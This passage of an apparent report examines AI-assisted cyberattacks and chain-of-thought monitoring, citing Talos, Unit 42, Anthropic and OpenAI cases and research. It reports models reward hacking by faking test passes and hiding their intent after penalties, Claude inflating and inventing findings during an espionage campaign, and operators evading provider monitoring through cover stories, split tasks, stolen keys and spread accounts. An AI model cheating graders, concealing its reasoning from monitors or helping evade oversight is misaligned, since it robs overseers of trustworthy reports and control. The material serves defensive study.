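A whole conversation is harder to disguise. The operator with the Android TVs began with a plausible request, and the real targets became clear only when the tool needed fixing. The model had supplied the tool's basic functions by the time it resisted.

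Other operators hardly disguised their aims. One Spanish-speaking operator gave an agent the standing identity of a "black-hat pentester", meaning a criminal hacker, and switched to an uncensored model when the first one resisted. The agent then broke into real apps, copied a database with more than 1,300 users and kept a diary of its actions against victims. An operator with an uncensored model has less reason to lie to it, so the agent's records may be more candid.

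Even extensive logs can lack evidence of the crime. Talos found AI conversations on the server of a Turkish-speaking operator who mined cryptocurrency on a network of hijacked computers, with up to 582 connected at once. The operator used AI to manage servers and fix code, but nothing in the conversations directly linked the AI to the mining tools.

### The agent that published its operator's files

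At least one attacker had already taken steps to leave fewer records. On 30 July 2026, Unit 42 described a campaign by a Chinese-speaking attacker who used a DeepSeek model through Hermes Agent, an open-source harness. The attacker emptied some folders after use and set Codex to limit storage of its responses. Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations and couldn't confirm whether the attacker had used Codex to develop attack code.

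But the Hermes agent exposed much of what was left when, in response to a message from the attacker, it started a file server in the attacker's home directory instead of a separate folder. Unit 42 could then read the attacker's access keys, target lists, command history and session logs. People also expose folders by mistake, but here the attacker's own care wasn't enough, because the agent could make the same mistake.

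The attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets, some by hand and some through the agent. Unit 42 confirmed that the attacker stole data from three organisations, the number of successful compromises given in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*. Unit 42 also confirmed that the attacker ran commands on 11 other systems. All these successes came from the manual part of the campaign, and the agent's own attempts failed. The total may be higher, because the attacker deleted a list of targets before Unit 42 found the server.

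A session from 7 May shows how much more investigators can learn from these logs than from the traces a victim sees. The agent first tried a flaw in Langflow, the same application that JADEPUFFER later attacked. It gave up after estimating that probably none of the 84 systems it had found were exploitable, and wrote that it should look for flaws affecting more systems. It then chose n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, partly because published attack code for it was popular.

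An internet search service listed 25,209 exposed n8n systems in China. The agent sampled about 100, checked the software version on roughly 40 and found three vulnerable versions. It then discovered that the attack needed a form open to the public, which none of the systems it checked had. The owner of a system it checked might have noticed the request for a version number, but the agent's reasons for sending it were in the attacker's log.

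### Notes that agents pass to one another

Notes that one agent leaves for another are harder to give up than old logs, because the next agent needs them to continue the work.

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, published on 2 September 2026, describes a ransomware attack in which several agents mapped a company's network, collected passwords and took over its systems. The attack took less than ten hours, and Unit 42 estimated that human teams would have needed about two weeks. The agents shared their results through structured Markdown files, which are plain text with simple marks for headings and lists.

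The operator could delete these files after the attack, if they were still accessible, or keep them on another machine from the start. Unit 42 doesn't say where it found them, so the case doesn't show how often victims would find such notes.

The attacker also told the agent to leave the company an 80-page report on its security, listing dozens of weaknesses the agents had exploited. Defenders can't count on getting such a report, but an attacker who wants to impress a victim during ransom negotiations has a reason to keep it readable.

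Unit 42 recommends watching for structured Markdown and for Python caches, which Python creates to load code faster. Both are weak evidence of an attack because programmers and ordinary coding agents create them too. Someone has to read a Markdown note to find out whether it is harmful.

The content can be very explicit. One instruction file in Talos's collection describes how to extract passwords and access keys, check whether they work and copy the data they protect. The operator had added notes in French on how many keys the process had collected. The agent needed much of the file's content to do the job, but it didn't need those counts.

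But operators can divide the work so that no single note describes the attack. Talos described a toolkit called Hephaestus with more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 sets of instructions for different stages. None of the agents had the full objective, and the instructions used neutral words. Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted, and the operators broke into a series of systems, mainly in Southeast Asia. The agents still depended on written instructions, but a monitor would have had to combine many of them to recognise the purpose.

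### Prompts and keys inside malware

Some malware queries a language model while running on a victim's machine. To use a commercial model, it needs a prompt telling the model what to write and an access key identifying the paying customer. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* points out that this makes the malware fragile, because it can no longer use the model if the provider cancels the key.

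SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, used these two requirements to search for such malware. According to SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay*, the team searched a year's worth of files on VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, for the distinctive patterns of AI companies' access keys. It found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most were non-malicious files in which someone had left a key by accident.

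The team also searched programs for text structured like a prompt and used small language models to judge whether the prompt was malicious. This helped it find MalTerminal, possibly the earliest known malware of this kind, which uses GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code for controlling the victim's machine. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used MalTerminal in an attack. It might have been a demonstration or a tool for security testing.

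A malware author can't delete the prompt like a comment, because it contains the model's instructions. But the author could hide the prompt and key with a packer, as Conficker's author hid the worm's code, or keep them on a separate server. Packing would defeat a simple text search until someone unpacked the file. If the prompt and key were on a separate server, the malware would have to contact it, and defenders could try to block that connection.

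Attackers who run an agent on someone else's model, as in the case Morin described, also expose the agent's instructions to the model's owner. Symantec, another security company, set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the decoy captured the full instructions of an agent designed to run an entire attack. The instructions included about 74 tools and let the agent take up to 100,000 actions without human approval.

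The operator had described the password theft as ordinary development work, but the agent's tools included some for stealing databases and managing botnets. The operator could easily lie about the task, but the agent still needed tools that could carry it out.

In the most recent large count, malware with AI features had rarely reached victims. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 samples, including some that only used an AI company's name as bait. Of these, 12 turned up on customers' computers, and Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the 12 as calling a model while running. Existing security products recognised all 12 by conventional means. The data from customers' computers ended in June 2025, so it could not include malware written after that.

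Most of the other samples were research code, security tests or ordinary malware with AI branding. Unit 42 counted detailed activity logs among the signs of research code, because it thought no real attacker would leave them on. Three months later, its review found descriptive comments in every real campaign it had tracked. A defender who assumes that attackers write code without logs or comments could mistake a real attack for a test.

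### When harmless code has the same comments

Even if attackers never remove their comments, false alarms can make comments useless as a signal. The number of false alarms depends on what a rule looks for. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company runs 1,000,000 harmless scripts and 100 malicious ones, and compares two rules. One looks for AI-style comments, and the other looks for a stated harmful purpose, such as a remark that the script will destroy data to force a payment.

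| | AI-style comments | Stated harmful purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmless scripts that match | 40% | 1 in 100,000 |
| False alarms | 400,000 | 10 |
| Share of malicious scripts that match | 80% | 50% |
| Malicious scripts caught | 80 | 50 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.02% | 83% |

The first rule catches more malicious scripts, but the company would have to check about 5,000 false alarms for each one. The second misses half of them but raises only 60 alarms in all. The difference comes from how common each feature is in malicious scripts compared with harmless ones:

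odds after a match = odds before × (share of malicious scripts that match / share of harmless scripts that match)

Before any check, the odds that a script is malicious are 100 to 1,000,000, or 1 to 10,000. AI-style comments are twice as common in malicious scripts, so finding them only doubles the odds, to 1 to 5,000. A stated harmful purpose is 50,000 times as common in malicious scripts, so finding one raises the odds to 5 to 1.

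If only 1% of harmless scripts had AI-style comments before the company's programmers began using coding agents, the first rule would now raise forty times as many false alarms as it would have then. Growing legitimate use of AI can therefore ruin this signal even if attackers do nothing to evade detection. The search for access keys on VirusTotal had a similar problem, since most of the files it found were harmless.

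AI-style comments could still help an analyst who already has another reason to suspect a script. If 10% of suspicious scripts are malicious, finding such comments in one raises the chance that it is malicious to about 18%. That could affect which script the analyst reads first, but it wouldn't justify blocking the script.

Ordinary AI use should cause fewer false alarms under the second rule, because harmless scripts are unlikely to describe a harmful purpose. Security tests are an exception, and a company that runs many of them would get more than ten false alarms. The rule also requires a tool that can interpret the text, since a keyword search would miss a purpose phrased in a new way. ESET reported in September 2026 that some malware authors now plant text meant to disrupt AI analysis, which shows that they respond to defenders who use models to read code.

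Operators can weaken the second rule more simply by giving the agent a cover story or splitting up the task. If only 5 of the 100 malicious scripts stated their purpose, the rule would catch those 5 and still raise 10 false alarms. Analysts could easily check all 15 alerts, but they would miss the other 95 malicious scripts.

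## What AI companies see when their models are misused

An operator who gives an agent a cover story must also give it tasks, and the company running the model receives both. The company can then check whether the tasks fit the story, which a victim often can't do.

### What reaches the provider

Each request to the model includes the results of earlier tool calls, so the provider receives much of what the agent steals as well as what it writes. In a 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic's model Claude took in far more data than it produced as text. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) treats this as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to a person.

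Providers also see work that never reaches a victim. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that produced social media posts criticising American technology policy. Some operators had ChatGPT polish internal work reports that set out their aims and how they planned to avoid detection by social networks. They presumably wrote these reports for their managers, so they had little reason to disguise their purpose.

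A provider can sometimes link accounts that look separate. OpenAI (2025) connected several ChatGPT accounts used for developing malware to a single Russian-language operator. Such links matter because an operator can spread suspicious requests thinly. Suppose that an automated check flags one in 1,000 of an operator's requests, and that staff look at an account once it has five flags. An operator who sends 5,000 requests from one account has about a 56% chance of reaching five. If the operator sends 100 requests from each of 50 accounts, the chance that any account reaches five is less than 1 in 200,000. A provider that recognises the 50 accounts as one operator's gets back to 56%. (The figures are invented, and real flags wouldn't be independent of one another.)

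Stolen access keys make this linking harder. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a French-speaking political activist who attacked European parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. The activist's software rotated between the keys, so the attacks mixed with traffic from the customers who owned the keys.

Providers are also limited to what happens on their own services, so Anthropic can see only activity on Claude. Google sees more because it also owns Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws on both Mandiant's cases and activity in Google's model, Gemini. It describes attackers moving from early experiments with AI to "industrial-scale" use. Google says the report also includes the first case in which it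 believes someone used AI to develop attack code for a previously unknown software flaw.

### How much of the reasoning users can read

Anthropic and OpenAI hide the raw chain of thought from their users. Claude gives users a summary, along with a coded reference that lets Anthropic's servers find the full reasoning when the next request arrives. OpenAI's Codex works similarly. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read everything it writes.

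Anthropic hides the reasoning mainly to stop other companies from using it to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Hiding it also makes it harder for an attacker to find out what the model suspected. A summary could still reveal some of this, and determined users have obtained the full text. Anthropic found that one AI lab had sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to extract the reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful methods in a larger campaign. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese AI companies, recovered hidden reasoning by feeding the coded references back to Claude in new sessions.

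These companies wanted training data. An attacker could in principle use similar methods to check whether a model had recognised an attack, but doing so would risk drawing attention.

### The extortion campaign of summer 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal, whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002, threatened to publish the data and usually demanded between $75,000 and $500,000.

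GTG-2002 kept standing instructions in a file that Claude Code uses as a guide in every session. According to the file, the operator was testing networks under official support contracts, but it also explained how to choose between targets. GTG-2002 then had Claude work out how much each victim could pay and write the ransom notes. No honest security test would involve that, so Anthropic could tell the cover story was false without a revealing chain of thought.

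The report also includes a summary of a session in which Claude lists extortion as the goal. Anthropic labels this example as simulated, so it is weak evidence of how openly Claude described the crimes at the time.

Anthropic doesn't say what drew its attention to GTG-2002. Its August report counts 17 victims "in just the last month" but gives no start date, so it is unclear how long the activity ran. In its later report on the espionage campaign, Anthropic says it identified the extortion case in June, but Enterprise Security Tech's *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Extortion Campaign Leveraging Its Claude Chatbot* (2025) dates the thefts to July. After banning the accounts, Anthropic began building a classifier for this kind of activity and added another detection method, which suggests its existing checks hadn't been good enough.

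### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

Claude did 80 to 90% of the practical work. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from scanning a system to attacking it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes on the task.

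The group disguised its purpose in two ways. Its members told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were running defensive tests. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own, and gave them to different copies of Claude. A copy checking whether a password worked might have no information about where the password came from.

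Neither disguise concealed the amount of activity. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second. Anthropic says "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. It doesn't say exactly what it measured or mention Claude's chain of thought, so the case isn't evidence that reading the reasoning helped. The case fits better with Unit 42's finding that speed revealed agents. An operator could spread the requests over more accounts, but would then have to manage all those accounts.

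Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began. After detecting it, the company investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them, so some of the attackers may have kept working during that time.

Throughout the campaign, Claude kept notes on stolen passwords, stolen data and the progress of each attack. These notes would help an investigator, but Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work. Like JADEPUFFER's comments, the notes could mislead anyone who relied on them alone, in this case into overestimating the damage.

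### Patterns across 832 banned accounts

Single cases can't show which kinds of misuse are typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classifies the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It uses ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques.

The records contained 13,873 observations of malicious activity, covering 482 techniques. Four-fifths of the 832 account holders had used Claude Code. Most wanted help with preparation, and 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network.

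Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much the model could help and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

That rise is hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. Their sample includes only accounts that Anthropic noticed and that had enough detail to classify, so it leaves out attackers who gave little away. The score also depends partly on how clear the attacker's intent was, so a good liar could get a lower score than a worse liar doing the same thing.

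GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, yet it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues think it scored higher because its software joined the techniques into an attack that could proceed largely on its own. A provider that checks one request at a time would miss this. It has to follow the sequence of requests, which in GTG-1002's case ran across many separate sessions.

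### What operators claim and what models work out

False claims of authorisation are common on other companies' models too. *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, Larsen's summary of Google's November 2025 threat report, mentions attackers who posed as students in a hacking contest. Attackers also commonly split a task into smaller requests. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-speaking operators who asked ChatGPT for malware one step at a time after it blocked their direct requests.

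The operator writes these claims, so they are poor evidence of what the operator wants. In biological research, Anthropic regards openly stated malicious intent as a sign that the user isn't very sophisticated. A monitor that looks for such statements will therefore mostly catch careless people.

A model's conclusions about the purpose of its task are different, because the operator doesn't write them. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese company was using Claude to pose as thousands of people on dating apps. Over two weeks, Claude sent about 2.4 million messages and talked with at least 25,000 people, who believed they were talking to a real person. The company's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation showed how the company was making money from the deception.

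In a small number of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, however, Claude's reasoning did identify the harm, for example when a user mentioned a serious illness or was in great distress. Claude stayed in character anyway, so the user saw no sign of its concern. The operator wrote the instructions but couldn't control what users revealed about themselves, so Claude received evidence that the instructions had left out.

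An attack on a computer network can provide similar evidence. An agent that is supposedly testing its own company's server may find another company's name on it, or customer records that a tester wouldn't need to copy. The model might mention this in its chain of thought, unless it has been trained not to.

But the operator can still strongly influence what the model concludes. GTG-1002 hid the overall purpose from each copy of Claude, so each may have had little to infer. A model can also explain suspicious facts away, as in the email case from Talos's logs. And when a model flags a problem, the operator can reword the request. One Russian-speaking operator had Claude draw up a system for rating a radio station's staff partly on political loyalty. When Claude pointed out the political element, the operator kept it under a neutral name.

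The dating-app case is the clearest example in these reports of a model inferring its operator's purpose, but Anthropic gives no figure for how often this happened and doesn't say that the model's reasoning led Anthropic to the operation. The case shows that a model can write down a purpose its operator has hidden, but it is poor evidence that a provider could rely on this to find attacks.

### What a ban tells the operator

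Spammers could test each change to a message on their own Hotmail accounts, and attackers can test malware against antivirus products in the same way. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, then kept altering and rebuilding it until the products no longer detected it.

An operator learns much less from a ban. It may come days or weeks after the activity that caused it, and after thousands of requests. The cause might have been a suspicious prompt, a remark in the hidden reasoning, the speed of the requests, a payment detail or a tip from outside. For instance, Anthropic first looked into the operator behind the radio station because of a tip from a group that investigates Russian influence. An operator who rewrote every prompt after a ban might be changing something the provider never looked at.

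Buying new accounts therefore often makes more sense than changing the text. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using for distillation, the traffic quickly moved to a second group.

Refusals and blocked requests are more informative to people misusing a model, because they are immediate and concern a particular request. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a grant application for research on making a virus more dangerous. The request led investigators to a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to AI models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days. The operator then built a test from prompts that Claude normally refused, to make sure the platform sent them to a more permissive model instead.

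The table compares what Anthropic has disclosed about five cases.

| Case | How the operator avoided suspicion | What led Anthropic to it | How long it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, extortion | Claimed to be an authorised tester | Not disclosed | At least about a month |
| GTG-1002, espionage | Claimed to be a security company and divided the tasks | Sustained activity | Start not disclosed; ten days of investigation after detection |
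| Activist with stolen keys | Mixed with honest customers' traffic | Not disclosed | A month |
| Dating apps | Used ordinary role-play instructions | Not disclosed | At least two weeks |
| Platform for virus research | Hid users' locations and used a service that kept no records | A blocked request | Start not disclosed; resumed within days of the ban |

In three of the five cases, other attackers can't learn from Anthropic's account what to change. Even the phrase "sustained activity" is only a vague hint. This secrecy probably helps the provider's signals last, but it also keeps outsiders from checking how well they work or whether attackers have begun to avoid them.

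### Moving to open-weight models

An operator can avoid all of this by running an open-weight model on private hardware, and can then try out different instructions without a provider noticing. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways of overseeing AI models in use, including chain-of-thought monitoring. For fifteen of them, the basic technology was already in commercial use. But the ratings apply to models hosted by commercial providers, and Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state running its own system.

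It is hard to say how many attackers have made this move, because providers can't count people who don't use their services and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. There seems to be no public estimate, only individual examples. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks*, a summary of Google's November 2025 report, mentions malware that used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The operator in Talos's logs who switched to an uncensored model may be another example. Using an open-weight model can still leave records, because many people rent access from a hosting company that could keep them.

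OpenAI reported in February 2026 that China's strategy for covert online operations favoured Chinese open-weight models run locally. But the two groups it described in June had used ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer in China, so they had to disguise their location. OpenAI said it couldn't tell why they chose ChatGPT.

Other attackers have gone to greater lengths to use a leading commercial model. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. Every attempt to reach it failed. Some attackers evidently think these models are worth the risk of exposure. But the providers' reports can describe only attackers who came to their services, and would look much the same even if most attackers used other models. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a commercial interest in people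 believing that criminals prefer their models.

It is also uncertain what an attacker would lose by switching. The DeepSeek agent in Unit 42's case failed where its operator succeeded by hand, but this is only one campaign, and a better harness or easier targets might have changed the result. A proper test would run both kinds of model with the same harness on the same practice networks.

Open-weight models wouldn't have to match the best closed models to be useful to attackers. Apart from one distillation case, the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more powerful Fable and Mythos. GTG-1002 ran its campaign with a model available in September 2025. To repeat that campaign, a group would need an open-weight model about as good and a similar harness, and public attack frameworks already provide much of the harness.

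Distillation may help open-weight models get there sooner. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and says the company used Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen models. Anthropic's research found that distillation can pass on dangerous cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about the subject, while Claude's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic is not a neutral party, but if it is right, models that nobody monitors are improving partly by training on the output of models that providers monitor.

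Many operators will probably use both commercial and open-weight models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) describe a break-in at Mexican government bodies and water utilities in which the attackers used both OpenAI's models and Claude. An operator could go further by using a commercial model for ordinary programming and an open-weight model for the incriminating work. The commercial provider would still have an accurate record of everything its model did, but that record might contain nothing about an attack.

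Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an international exchange where AI companies, cloud platforms and others would pool warning signs. This could help piece together an attack spread over several commercial services. Anthropic already shares some findings with other AI companies. But the exchange would receive nothing about the part of an attack that ran on the operator's own machine.

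## OpenAI's experiment in penalising visible bad intent

Even if every attacker used a commercial model, the provider's own training could make the model's chain of thought unreliable as evidence. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published in March 2025. They penalised a model whenever its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating, but its chain of thought stopped revealing the intention.

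### How models come to cheat in training

Reasoning models learn partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes text like that in the high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI trains its reasoning models this way to think before they answer, according to *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the company's safety document for that model.

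Graders are usually programs or other models, and they can't check everything. A model is reward hacking when it exploits a flaw in the grading to get a high score without doing the task properly. On programming tasks, the grader often runs a set of tests, which a model can sometimes pass with code that does nothing useful.

Baker and colleagues studied an advanced reasoning model that did this often. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes several cases. When the tests only checked whether a function reported success, the model wrote one that always did. In another task, it built an empty imitation of a data-analysis library and replaced 19 project files with copies until all the tests passed. Two of its tricks worked in nearly every training environment, and the researchers had to fix the flaws by hand.

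### The effect of the penalty

The researchers used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, as the monitor. Its task was often easy because the chain of thought contained remarks such as "Let's hack". It did better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions. This is unsurprising for code, because a change to a test might be a legitimate correction, and the reasoning can show whether it is.

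They then used the monitor's findings in training, scoring an attempt lower if its chain of thought showed an intention to cheat. Landymore's *OpenAI Scientists’ Efforts to Make an AI Lie and Cheat Less Backfired* describes one task before and after this change. At first the model wrote plainly that it would make the tests appear to pass by getting them skipped. After the penalty, it listed several possible approaches and didn't mention cheating. It still learned to cheat, and OpenAI described the cheating as "undetectable by the monitor".

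The penalty also slightly improved the model's capabilities. A developer who watched only test scores and alert counts would have seen better performance and less apparent cheating, and might have called the training a success.

### Why the words went and the cheating stayed

The arithmetic of reinforcement learning shows how this can happen without the model ever planning to hide anything. In a common version, which Yan and Hewitt (2026) used in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, the model makes a group of *G* attempts at the same task. Training compares the score *R* of each attempt with the group's average:

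*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − (*R*₁ + … + *R*_G)/*G*

Training makes that attempt's text, including its chain of thought, more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if *A* is negative.

Suppose that a model makes eight attempts at a task that is too hard for it. An attempt scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and the penalty takes away 1 point for admitting to cheating. (The numbers are invented.)

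| Kind of attempt | Number | Score without penalty | *A* without penalty | Score with penalty | *A* with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, fails the tests | 2 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Cheats and says so | 5 | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Cheats without saying so | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.875 |

The penalty makes training encourage only silent cheating, instead of encouraging both kinds equally. One silent cheating attempt among the eight, perhaps silent by chance, is enough to start this shift, and after many rounds most attempts would cheat silently.

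The penalty could still encourage honesty on easier tasks, because an honest attempt that passed the tests would score 1, the same as silent cheating. But the grader can't tell the two apart, and on tasks the model can't do honestly, only silent cheating is rewarded.

The model could easily drop the statement because it could cheat without it. Writing a function that always reports success takes very little reasoning. In the spam model of Dalvi and colleagues, dropping the statement would be a change that loses the sender almost nothing. Cheating that required long planning would be harder to keep out of the text.

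### Alerts that stay out of training

A monitor that only raises alerts doesn't have this effect, because neither flagging an attempt nor having a person read the alert changes the model's parameters. The next attempt is as likely to be candid as the last. OpenAI's researchers recommended that developers of advanced reasoning models "refrain from applying strong supervision directly" to the chain of thought for now.

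Alerts can still influence training, but more slowly. Korbak and colleagues point out that if developers use a monitor to find and repair flaws in their training tasks, this may put pressure on the chain of thought over several training runs. Developers repair the flaws that models exploit openly, because the monitor finds them, but the flaws that models exploit silently remain and continue to reward silent cheating in the next run.

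Human raters can also influence how a model reasons. If they see its reasoning alongside its answers, they may prefer answers with pleasant reasoning, and a grader trained on their ratings will pass that preference on to the model. Korbak and colleagues also worry that developers who show users the full chain of thought will feel pressure to make it look safe. Anthropic's and OpenAI's practice of hiding it may therefore help keep it candid.

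### Grading only the answer

Training with a grader that never sees the chain of thought can still change it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two ways this "feedback spillover" can happen. First, a chain of thought that discusses cheating is more likely to lead to an answer that mentions it, so penalising such answers also discourages the reasoning that came before them. Second, the same parameters produce both reasoning and answers, so a habit learned in answers can carry over into reasoning. The model may stop mentioning cheating in its reasoning but continue to cheat.

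Yan and Hewitt trained three open-weight models, without penalising any words, on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions or the task's obvious purpose. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model with a correct reward.

| Task | What training rewarded | How often the trained models cheated | What the reasoning looked like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an answer within a word limit | Going over the limit | 100% | Mostly about staying within the limit |
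| Compare two answers that people liked equally | Preferring Google's Gemini to Anthropic's Claude | 93–100% | Rarely mentioned which model wrote the answer |
| Solve a programming problem | Passing some of the tests but not all | 59–67% | Sometimes a draft of the solution, sometimes just a phrase such as "Output code" |

The copies with a correct reward broke the rules 5% of the time on average. The monitor flagged only 18% of the cases in which the wrongly rewarded models cheated. A stronger monitor did no better on the second task but somewhat better on the first and third, where the reasoning held useful clues such as a long list of topics to cover.

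The monitor in this experiment saw the task and the reasoning but not the answer. Counting the words in the answers would have caught every violation of the limit, so the 18% reflects how little the reasoning revealed, not how much cheating would escape notice in practice. The tasks were also artificial, and the training runs were short. Still, the result doesn't depend on the instructions directly contradicting the reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the instructions, monitoring got worse for two of the three models and better for the third.

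The models' reasoning followed the instructions, but training had changed what they wrote afterwards. Calling this concealment would be misleading, because the models may not have had any thought about breaking the limit that could appear in the chain of thought. Similarly, in Bürger and colleagues' experiments, a patient's sex could affect a diagnosis without appearing in the text.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found something similar with cheating on programming tasks. All four models in the study learned to cheat. When told not to, they cheated later and less, but their reasoning often hid or disguised it. One model recognised a trick as reward hacking but described its own use of it as a way to prevent reward hacking. None of these models had a reason to hide anything from a monitor.

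Researchers have had some success reversing the damage. Yan and Hewitt had another language model work out from the training records what the reward favoured. They then trained a fresh copy of each model to mention this in its reasoning, which raised the share of cheating that the monitor caught from 18% to 85%. But on the comparison task, the method also caused false alarms about models that had learned the correct behaviour.

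Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a final stage of training that strengthens the connection between the reasoning *C* and the output *O*. It increases their mutual information,

*I*(*C*; *O*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *C*)

where *H*(*O*) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and *H*(*O* | *C*) is what remains afterwards. In three test models with damaged reasoning, this restored most or all of the lost monitorability. The researchers knew that those models had a problem. A developer who doesn't know would have to apply the extra training as a precaution.

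### Reasoning that graders saw by accident

Developers who want to keep graders from seeing the chain of thought sometimes fail. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to graders in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that a separate error affected less than 0.01% of episodes for Opus 4.6, and that graders saw the reasoning of the earlier Opus 4 after a miscommunication within Anthropic.

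Redwood, an AI safety research group, thought that checking 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have revealed the larger error. At a rate of 8%, the chance that none of the 100 would be affected is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of revealing the smaller error.

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. OpenAI then built a system to detect the mistake automatically and found it in its own past training too. Micah Carroll and colleagues disclosed this in May 2026 in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts in training.

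OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done substantial harm. It let Redwood comment on a draft, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* sets out the evidence:

- Seeing the chain of thought made no easily measurable difference to the scores that the graders gave.
- OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training.
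- OpenAI repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on the score. It didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In separate experiments, OpenAI graded the chain of thought on purpose and didn't see the changes it was testing for. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident did in any released model.

In its simplest form, the monitorability score multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor flags by the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones would score 0.81. OpenAI has published code for calculating the score, along with some of its tests, but left out tests that rely on private or restricted data.

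The reviewer at Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused. The reviewer still worried about rare remarks. If a model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalised only those, it would penalise 15 attempts in every million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The model could learn to leave out such remarks while its average monitorability score stayed the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

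Fifteen in a million may still be a lot of training. The reviewer guessed that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. If seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the affected scores, that would be up to 1.5 billion tokens, possibly more than in almost any published study of how quickly such training damages monitorability. OpenAI's experiments are reassuring about the features they measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but rare admissions might disappear faster.

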